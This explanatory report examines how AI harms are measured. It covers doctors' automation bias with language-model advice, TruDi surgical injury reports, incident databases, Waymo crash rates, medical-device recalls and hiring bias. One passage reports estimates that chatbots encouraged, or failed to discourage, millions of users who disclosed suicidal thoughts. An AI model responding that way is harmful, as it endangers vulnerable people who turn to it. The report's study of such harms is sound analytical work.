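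Errors in language models' advice still mislead doctors, even though the models can explain their advice in sentences, which should be easier to follow than a heatmap. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14.0 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

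A supporting citation can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, the doctor adopted the model's answer 34 percent of the time without a citation and 77 percent with one. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor resisted the model 92 percent of the time without a citation but only 35 percent with one. The questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that citations made the doctors trust the model more, whether or not its advice was correct.

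Several other studies found no clear gain in accuracy from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5 percent, but this further increase was not statistically significant. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 general practitioners explanations in four formats. The doctors trusted highlighted text most, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy.

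The best recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

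Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues still found a benefit after adjusting for this difference, but not when they considered only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

The study's figures give little support for its suggestion that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4 percent of the time with the reasoning and 30.6 percent with the diagnosis alone. A list of five possible diagnoses did worse, with radiologists following its first suggestion in 80 percent of such cases. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly because it made radiologists more likely to accept correct advice.

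This is valuable if the advice is usually right. But it means a trial can show that explanations help without testing whether they protect anyone from a faulty system. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for instance, explanations improved accuracy, but the researchers tested only correct advice.

Experience may offer some protection against automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin diagnosis in which a language model's explanations increased this bias among lay people, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

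Telling doctors when to doubt an AI system may help more than telling them how it reached its answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The ratings showed doctors which answers to check without revealing how ChatGPT had reached them, though they would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

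### Injury reports about AI-assisted surgery

Patients have reported injuries during surgery, but the role of AI in them is uncertain. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its seller, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021.

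In the roughly three years before that, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain through the nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull.

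Two women who had strokes after an artery was damaged have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had surgery in June 2022, and surgeons later removed part of her skull to make room for her swelling brain. Donna Fernihough had surgery in May 2023. Her lawsuit alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of it. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the cases are weaker evidence against the device than they would be if different surgeons had operated.

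Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It says there is "no credible evidence" linking the device or its AI to any injury.

Integra is right that the reports are limited as evidence. Nobody has confirmed them, they often lack detail, companies can have trade secrets redacted, and several reports may describe one incident. They also don't show how many operations used TruDi. If, hypothetically, surgeons used it in 10,000 operations before the change and 125,000 after, then 8 reports before and 100 after would be the same rate. Without the real number of operations, we cannot conclude from the increase in reports that the device became more dangerous.

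TruDi tracked instruments before it had AI. Acclarent said the new software identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chose. If the system displayed an instrument in the wrong place, the fault could lie in the older tracking technology, the new software, how staff set up the system, or a combination of these.

Reports about other devices describe similar problems. One alleged that Sonio Detect, software for prenatal ultrasound, mislabelled parts of the fetus, but mentioned no harm to a patient. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio Detect, says the report does not indicate a safety issue. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event and harmed nobody. It attributed some of the other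 reports to problems with displaying data, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

To establish whether AI contributed to the strokes, investigators would need to know where TruDi showed the instruments, where the instruments actually were, and whether the surgeon was relying on the new features. They could then repeat the navigation with the older software, much as Uber replayed the Tempe crash. The lawsuits may produce some of this evidence, but Reuters could not examine the surgeon's records in Ralph's case or the material supporting Fernihough's claims because a protective order covers both.

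## How often these harms occur

The FDA received at least 100 reports about the TruDi surgical system after its maker added AI, but nobody has published how many operations surgeons performed with it. Most figures on AI harms similarly lack a count of how often the systems were used. Editors, regulators and automated news monitors have collected thousands of incidents, but for most kinds of AI system nobody can say how likely a given person is to be harmed.

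### What a rate requires

To calculate a rate, researchers need a definition of the harm, a count of how often it happened, and a denominator, such as the number of decisions, miles or patients. To judge whether the software made things worse, they also need the rate of harm caused by the people who would otherwise have done the job.

As of July 2025 there was no agreed definition of an AI "incident", according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The choice of definition can greatly change a count. From records of the same pymetrics models, one could count the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, the 39,986 applications that Black applicants sent to those positions, or the 11,513 extra applications that would have gone forward at equal selection rates.

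A rising count does not necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things, which can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = *E* × *h* × *r*

The number of harms recorded in a database depends on how much people use the system, how many harms occur per use, and what share of those harms someone records. Suppose a system makes 1 million decisions in its first year and harms one person in 1,000. If one harm in 100 is recorded, the database gains 10 entries. The next year the system makes 3 million decisions and harms one person in 2,000, but journalists have become interested and one harm in 50 is recorded, so the database gains 30 entries. The yearly count has tripled even though each decision is half as likely to harm someone.

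Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which Americans told chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged the person, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell as a share of these conversations from about 60 percent to 33 percent.

The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty in their inputs, the researchers found only a 59 percent probability that exposure had risen while harm per use had fallen. The estimate also counts bad responses, and nobody knows how many of those led to an injury. Still, the example shows how a product can become safer per use while hurting more people.

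### What the incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is the best-known public collection of AI incidents. Its editors review submissions, mostly based on news reports, and number each incident they accept. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. By the end of July 2026, the numbering had reached 1618.

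The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Its software searches news in many languages and found 435 AI incidents in January 2026. The monitor listed about 19,660 entries in early December 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September.

That is roughly 25 new entries a day, but many of them involve no harm. The monitor includes "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm later. Recent examples are a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service about the dangers of AI, and Tesla's announcement that it hopes to offer autonomous driving worldwide by 2027. Some entries labelled as incidents are near misses too, such as a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff stopped before the victim lost any money.

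Most entries in either collection have little to do with hiring, lending, driving or medicine. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to sort incidents in the AI Incident Database by type of harm. Deliberate misuse is the largest category, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is to make deepfake videos. About half of the incidents were intentional. The model labeled 26 percent as involving systems that would be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, a category that includes hiring software.

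The AI Incident Database's site has a version of these classifications that covers 988 incidents. That version classifies 115 of them (12 percent) as unfair discrimination and misrepresentation. The category includes systems that portray a group unfairly as well as biased decisions about jobs or loans.

The share of incidents involving physical injury is harder to establish. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 by theme and puts 18, or 12 percent, under physical-world systems such as robotaxis and surgical navigation. The previous roundup, covering February to April, put 7 of 109, or 6 percent, under that theme. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many incidents caused an injury. Only about a third of the 18 titles describe someone being struck, injured or killed. Others describe a delivery robot hitting a bus shelter or a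 robotaxi catching fire after driving over a firework. Several deaths are also listed under a different theme because they involve chatbots.

### How news coverage shapes the counts

Incidents that journalists don't cover rarely enter either the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor or the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD acknowledges that the results probably cover only a subset of all incidents. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and cases that attract a lot of attention.

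An editor's interests can also change the totals. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and searched for earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. Judging by the titles, at least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country with fewer than 2 million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Entries also appear long after the events. Two women had strokes after surgery with TruDi in 2022 and 2023, but both cases entered the database in 2026. They would look like recent incidents on a chart based on when entries were added. If the chart used the date of injury instead, the totals for earlier years would keep rising as late entries were added. Stanford HAI warns that the number of recorded incidents keeps changing, even for previous years.

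Duplicates are a particular problem for automated collection. On December 4, 2026, the OECD monitor created two entries for one fall in the price of Bitcoin, which investors blamed on fears that AI would break its encryption. The total can also fall. Two days after the mid-September list, the OECD site showed about 17,048 entries, nearly 600 fewer. The software may have merged or reclassified some entries, so subtracting one total from another does not reliably give the number of new incidents.

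Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for chatbot self-harm cases and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which looks like an almost tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Entries can also represent very different numbers of people. The same researchers found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all came from two entries that summarised a widespread problem. In the May to July batch, an entry about Discord wrongly banning more than 8,000 users counts as one incident in a chart, as does an entry about scammers who used AI-generated pictures of a missing dog to try to get money from one family.

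Classification adds further uncertainty. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that human reviewers apply definitions inconsistently and bring their own biases. A language model sorts faster and possibly more consistently, but it still relies on the same news reports. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that its model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and advises treating the patterns as indicative.

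The OECD has tried to correct for the growth in coverage by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related news events. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of the monitor's results, reports that incidents are rising but this ratio is stable. This suggests that the increase largely reflects more news about AI. It does not show that AI is as safe as before, because the number of news events is a poor measure of how much AI is used. If a hospital tool started to harm twice as many patients and no newspaper reported it, the ratio would stay the same.

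The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups news reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. These shares can show which harms are gaining media attention, but not how often the harms occur.

A survey by McKinsey and Stanford HAI asked organisations directly, so its figures don't depend on news coverage. In both 2024 and 2025, 8 percent reported an AI incident. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. These figures have a known denominator, but they count organisations rather than people, and a company can report only the failures it has noticed.

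### One lawsuit, thousands of applications

The weakness of these counts is clearest in hiring. Of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, Atherton puts five under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. Two of the five concern alleged price-setting for petrol and for rents. Only one, the lawsuit against Eightfold, is about scoring job applicants. The previous batch had no employment category.

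The pymetrics records come from one vendor and cover applications made from 2018 to 2022. They contain 39,986 applications from Black applicants to positions with adverse impact against them, or 25.87 percent of all applications from Black applicants. A database of AI incidents could reasonably give the whole study a single entry, and it would have had nothing to record until researchers obtained the data and published their results in 2026.

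Incident databases cannot show which harms are most common. For example, they have more entries on manipulated election videos in Kosovo than on biased hiring software worldwide, but this does not mean the videos are a bigger problem. The databases are good for their main purpose, which is finding examples and learning how systems fail.

In hospital software too, visible errors are easier to report than missed warnings. One entry from early 2026 describes an apparently AI-generated sepsis alert that prompted staff to consider giving intravenous fluids to a dialysis patient, for whom they could be dangerous. A clinician intervened in time, and somebody could describe the event to a journalist. Epic's first sepsis model failed to flag 1,709 hospital stays with sepsis at Michigan, but none of those failures would have been noticeable at the time.

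### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

Companies know about many failures that never reach the news. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped companies would share their records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he explains that they mostly have not, because a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. This gives the organisations that best understand a failure a reason not to record it.

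McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This might make products safer, but it could also keep evidence from victims, as happened when Workday's lawyers directed its bias tests and a court ruled that the results were privileged. A system that encourages engineers to report mistakes freely needs some protection from lawsuits, but that protection disadvantages people who have already been harmed.

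Governments could instead require companies to report incidents. The EU's AI Act obliges companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish these reports. California's law covers only a few developers of the most advanced models, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. Neither law would produce a public count of people unfairly refused a job. McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, because they have experience sharing information about software vulnerabilities and companies resist this kind of sharing less.

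### Crashes on the road

Road safety has much better data, because crashes are hard to hide and US regulators require companies to report them. A 2021 NHTSA standing order covers certain crashes involving driverless cars or Level 2 driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot.

In the first ten months or so, companies reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, of which Tesla reported 273. These counts do not show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous, since Tesla had many more such cars on the road than most competitors, and its cars could report crashes remotely, while other carmakers often had to wait for a customer to complain. NHTSA could not calculate crash rates because it did not have the number of miles driven with each system. Tesla also redacted parts of its reports, which makes them harder for outsiders to interpret.

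NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and a minor crash involving a driverless car counts only if it causes at least $1,000 of property damage. These changes reduce companies' paperwork, but they also mean that crash counts from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. A later fall in reports could be due to safer cars or just to the narrower criteria.

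The AI Incident Database records far fewer crashes than the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that Tesla was the company named most often in the database, with 39 incidents. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in its Autopilot investigation. Many had nothing to do with Autopilot, but the 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path are still more than five times the database's total for the company.

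### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human at the wheel, so researchers can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Waymo's own researchers found that its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Crashes that injured a pedestrian were 92 percent less common.

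Waymo's driverless cars also led to fewer insurance claims than expected from human drivers, according to a comparison by Waymo and Swiss Re, a large insurer. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, there were 9 claims for property damage and 2 for bodily injury. Human drivers would have been expected to generate about 78 and 26 over the same distance.

| | Waymo, claims per million miles | Human drivers, claims per million miles | Difference |
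|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 0.36 | 3.08 | −88% |
| Bodily injury | 0.08 | 1.03 | −92% |

One objection to both studies is that Waymo employees wrote the first and helped write the second. The company could not easily hide many serious crashes, because the crash reports also go to NHTSA, and other drivers and their insurers have good reason to file a claim when Waymo is at fault. But outsiders still depend on Waymo for the number of miles its cars drive.

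Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers depend heavily on the human benchmark. NHTSA estimates that police never learn of about 32 percent of crashes with injuries, whereas a robotaxi records nearly every contact. Suppose police records show 2 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. The true rate would be about 2/0.68, or 2.9. A robotaxi rate of 1 injury crash per million miles is 50 percent lower than the first figure and 66 percent lower than the second. Waymo's researchers make this kind of correction, which is reasonable but increases the company's measured advantage.

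The average human driver is also a low standard in some respects, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Swiss Re therefore made a second comparison, with human drivers of recent models, many of which have automatic emergency braking. The reductions were still 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for bodily injury. With gaps this large, a somewhat different benchmark would probably not reverse the result.

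Deaths are too rare for a similar conclusion. The United States had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2024. At that rate, 56.7 million miles would produce 0.68 deaths on average, and the chance of no deaths would be *e*⁻⁰·⁶⁸, or 51 percent. A company would need to log about 250 million miles without a death before the chance of doing so at the human rate fell to 5 percent. Even one death would increase the number of miles needed. City streets also have a different death rate from the country as a whole, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

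The two studies cover Waymo's driving up to January 2025, and the company has since expanded. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 includes Waymo cars that entered closed construction zones on freeways, and one that drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away. Results from familiar city streets may not apply to such conditions. Another entry describes a Waymo blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, which could lead to a death that no crash rate would include.

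For ordinary injuries, the evidence strongly suggests that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the roads studied. It is weak evidence about other companies' systems, because Cruise's robotaxi used different software and Tesla's Level 2 systems depend on a human supervisor. Nobody has published comparable figures for either company that separate the software's performance from the driver's.

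### Recalls and injury reports for medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Companies had issued 182 recalls, which affected 60 of the devices, or 6 percent. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common problem was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

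This is useful evidence that many faults emerge only after a device reaches patients. But the 6 percent is a share of devices, and one of those devices may have served a hundred patients and another a million. A company may also discover a fault and correct it before anyone is injured, and this still counts as a recall. A device that was never recalled may still be unsafe, since a company that tests its products thoroughly after release may have more recalls than one that doesn't.

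Reports of injuries and malfunctions measure harm more directly. The Reuters investigation that examined TruDi counted 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI products. At least 115 of them, or 8 percent, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others might involve a broken part unrelated to AI, or a software fault that the person filing the report did not recognise.

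As with TruDi, these reports don't include how many times the devices were used. Researchers would also need to know how often patients came to harm with the older method. If surgeons injure an artery in 1 of 1,000 operations without AI and in 1 of 2,000 with it, the device will still generate injury reports even though it halves the risk.

Many hospital prediction tools are missing from these figures. Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation, so it was not among the 950 devices. The best numbers for such tools come from hospitals that compare predictions with patients' records, as Michigan did. These comparisons give error rates for a known number of patients, but they do not count injuries.

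### Why complaints undercount unfair decisions

People hurt in a crash know that it happened, but before complaining, a rejected applicant has to learn that software was involved, suspect that it was unfair, and decide that a complaint is worth the effort. Suppose a screening tool unfairly rejects 10,000 people. If one in ten learns about the software, one in twenty of those suspects discrimination, and one in ten of those who do complains, the regulator receives five complaints.

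These fractions are invented, but the real ones are probably also small, since New York City received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years.

Complaints can also overstate how often harm occurs. The New York regulator found lawful reasons for the decisions behind the Apple Card complaints, and Workday argues that its AI never assessed most of the people who joined the age discrimination claim. The number of people who sue depends on publicity and on how lawyers define the group, so the number harmed could be higher or lower.

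Complete records of decisions give much better estimates of how often harm occurs. In the pymetrics data, the 39,986 applications to flagged positions imply roughly 155,000 from Black applicants overall. If 11,513 more would have gone forward at equal selection rates, about 7 percent of Black applicants' applications lost a recommendation because of gaps in those rates. This is probably the closest thing to a harm rate for hiring software. However, it counts every gap as unfair, though some might reflect real differences in suitability for the job, and it doesn't show how many of these applicants a human recruiter would have rejected.

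US mortgage decisions are better documented than any other decisions about individuals because of the reports that Bhutta and colleagues used. No equivalent records exist for student lenders such as Earnest, which generally are not allowed to ask about race. Employers are allowed to collect this data in hiring but seldom publish it.

### Whether anyone records the role of opacity

None of these sources records whether opacity caused or worsened a harm. The classifications on the AI Incident Database's site include a category for incidents whose main risk is "Lack of transparency or interpretability", but at most eight of the 988 classified incidents can be in it. The category is part of a group for system failures and limitations, which contains 261 incidents, and 253 of those are in another category, for systems that lacked capability or robustness.

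That figure greatly understates how often opacity matters. Each incident gets one main category, so a robotaxi that drags a pedestrian will probably count as a capability failure even if the company then conceals what happened. Opacity also makes incidents less likely to be discovered, and therefore less likely to be counted at all.

To record opacity's role in an incident properly, someone would have to establish who lacked which information and whether having it would have changed the outcome. News reports written in the days after an event rarely contain this. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty about the cause, severity and technical details of an incident is unavoidable. In Tempe and San Francisco, investigators needed months and access to the cars' data to work out the causes.

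The table gives the most informative figure for each domain. The figures measure different things, so comparing them does not show which domains are more dangerous.

| Domain | Best available number | Denominator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software | About 7% of Black applicants' applications lost a recommendation because of gaps at flagged positions | Roughly 155,000 applications to pymetrics positions | One vendor, with data ending in 2022 and no measure of job performance |
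| Mortgage lending | Refusals 2 percentage points more common for Black applicants than for comparable white applicants | Nearly 9 million applications | Information missing from the data may explain part of the gap |
| Driverless cars | 0.08 injury claims per million miles for Waymo, against about 1.03 for human drivers | 25.3 million miles | Only two claims, one company, and too few miles to compare deaths |
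| Driver assistance | 13 fatal crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something in its path | None published | No rate, and no comparison with unassisted driving |
| AI medical devices | 60 devices recalled | 950 authorised devices | Counts devices rather than injured patients |
| Hospital prediction tools | 67% of sepsis cases missed by Epic's first model | 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis at Michigan | A missed alert is not necessarily an injury, and Epic has since replaced the model |
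| AI incidents of all kinds | 362 incidents in 2025, as reported by Stanford HAI | None | Depends on news coverage and editors' choices |
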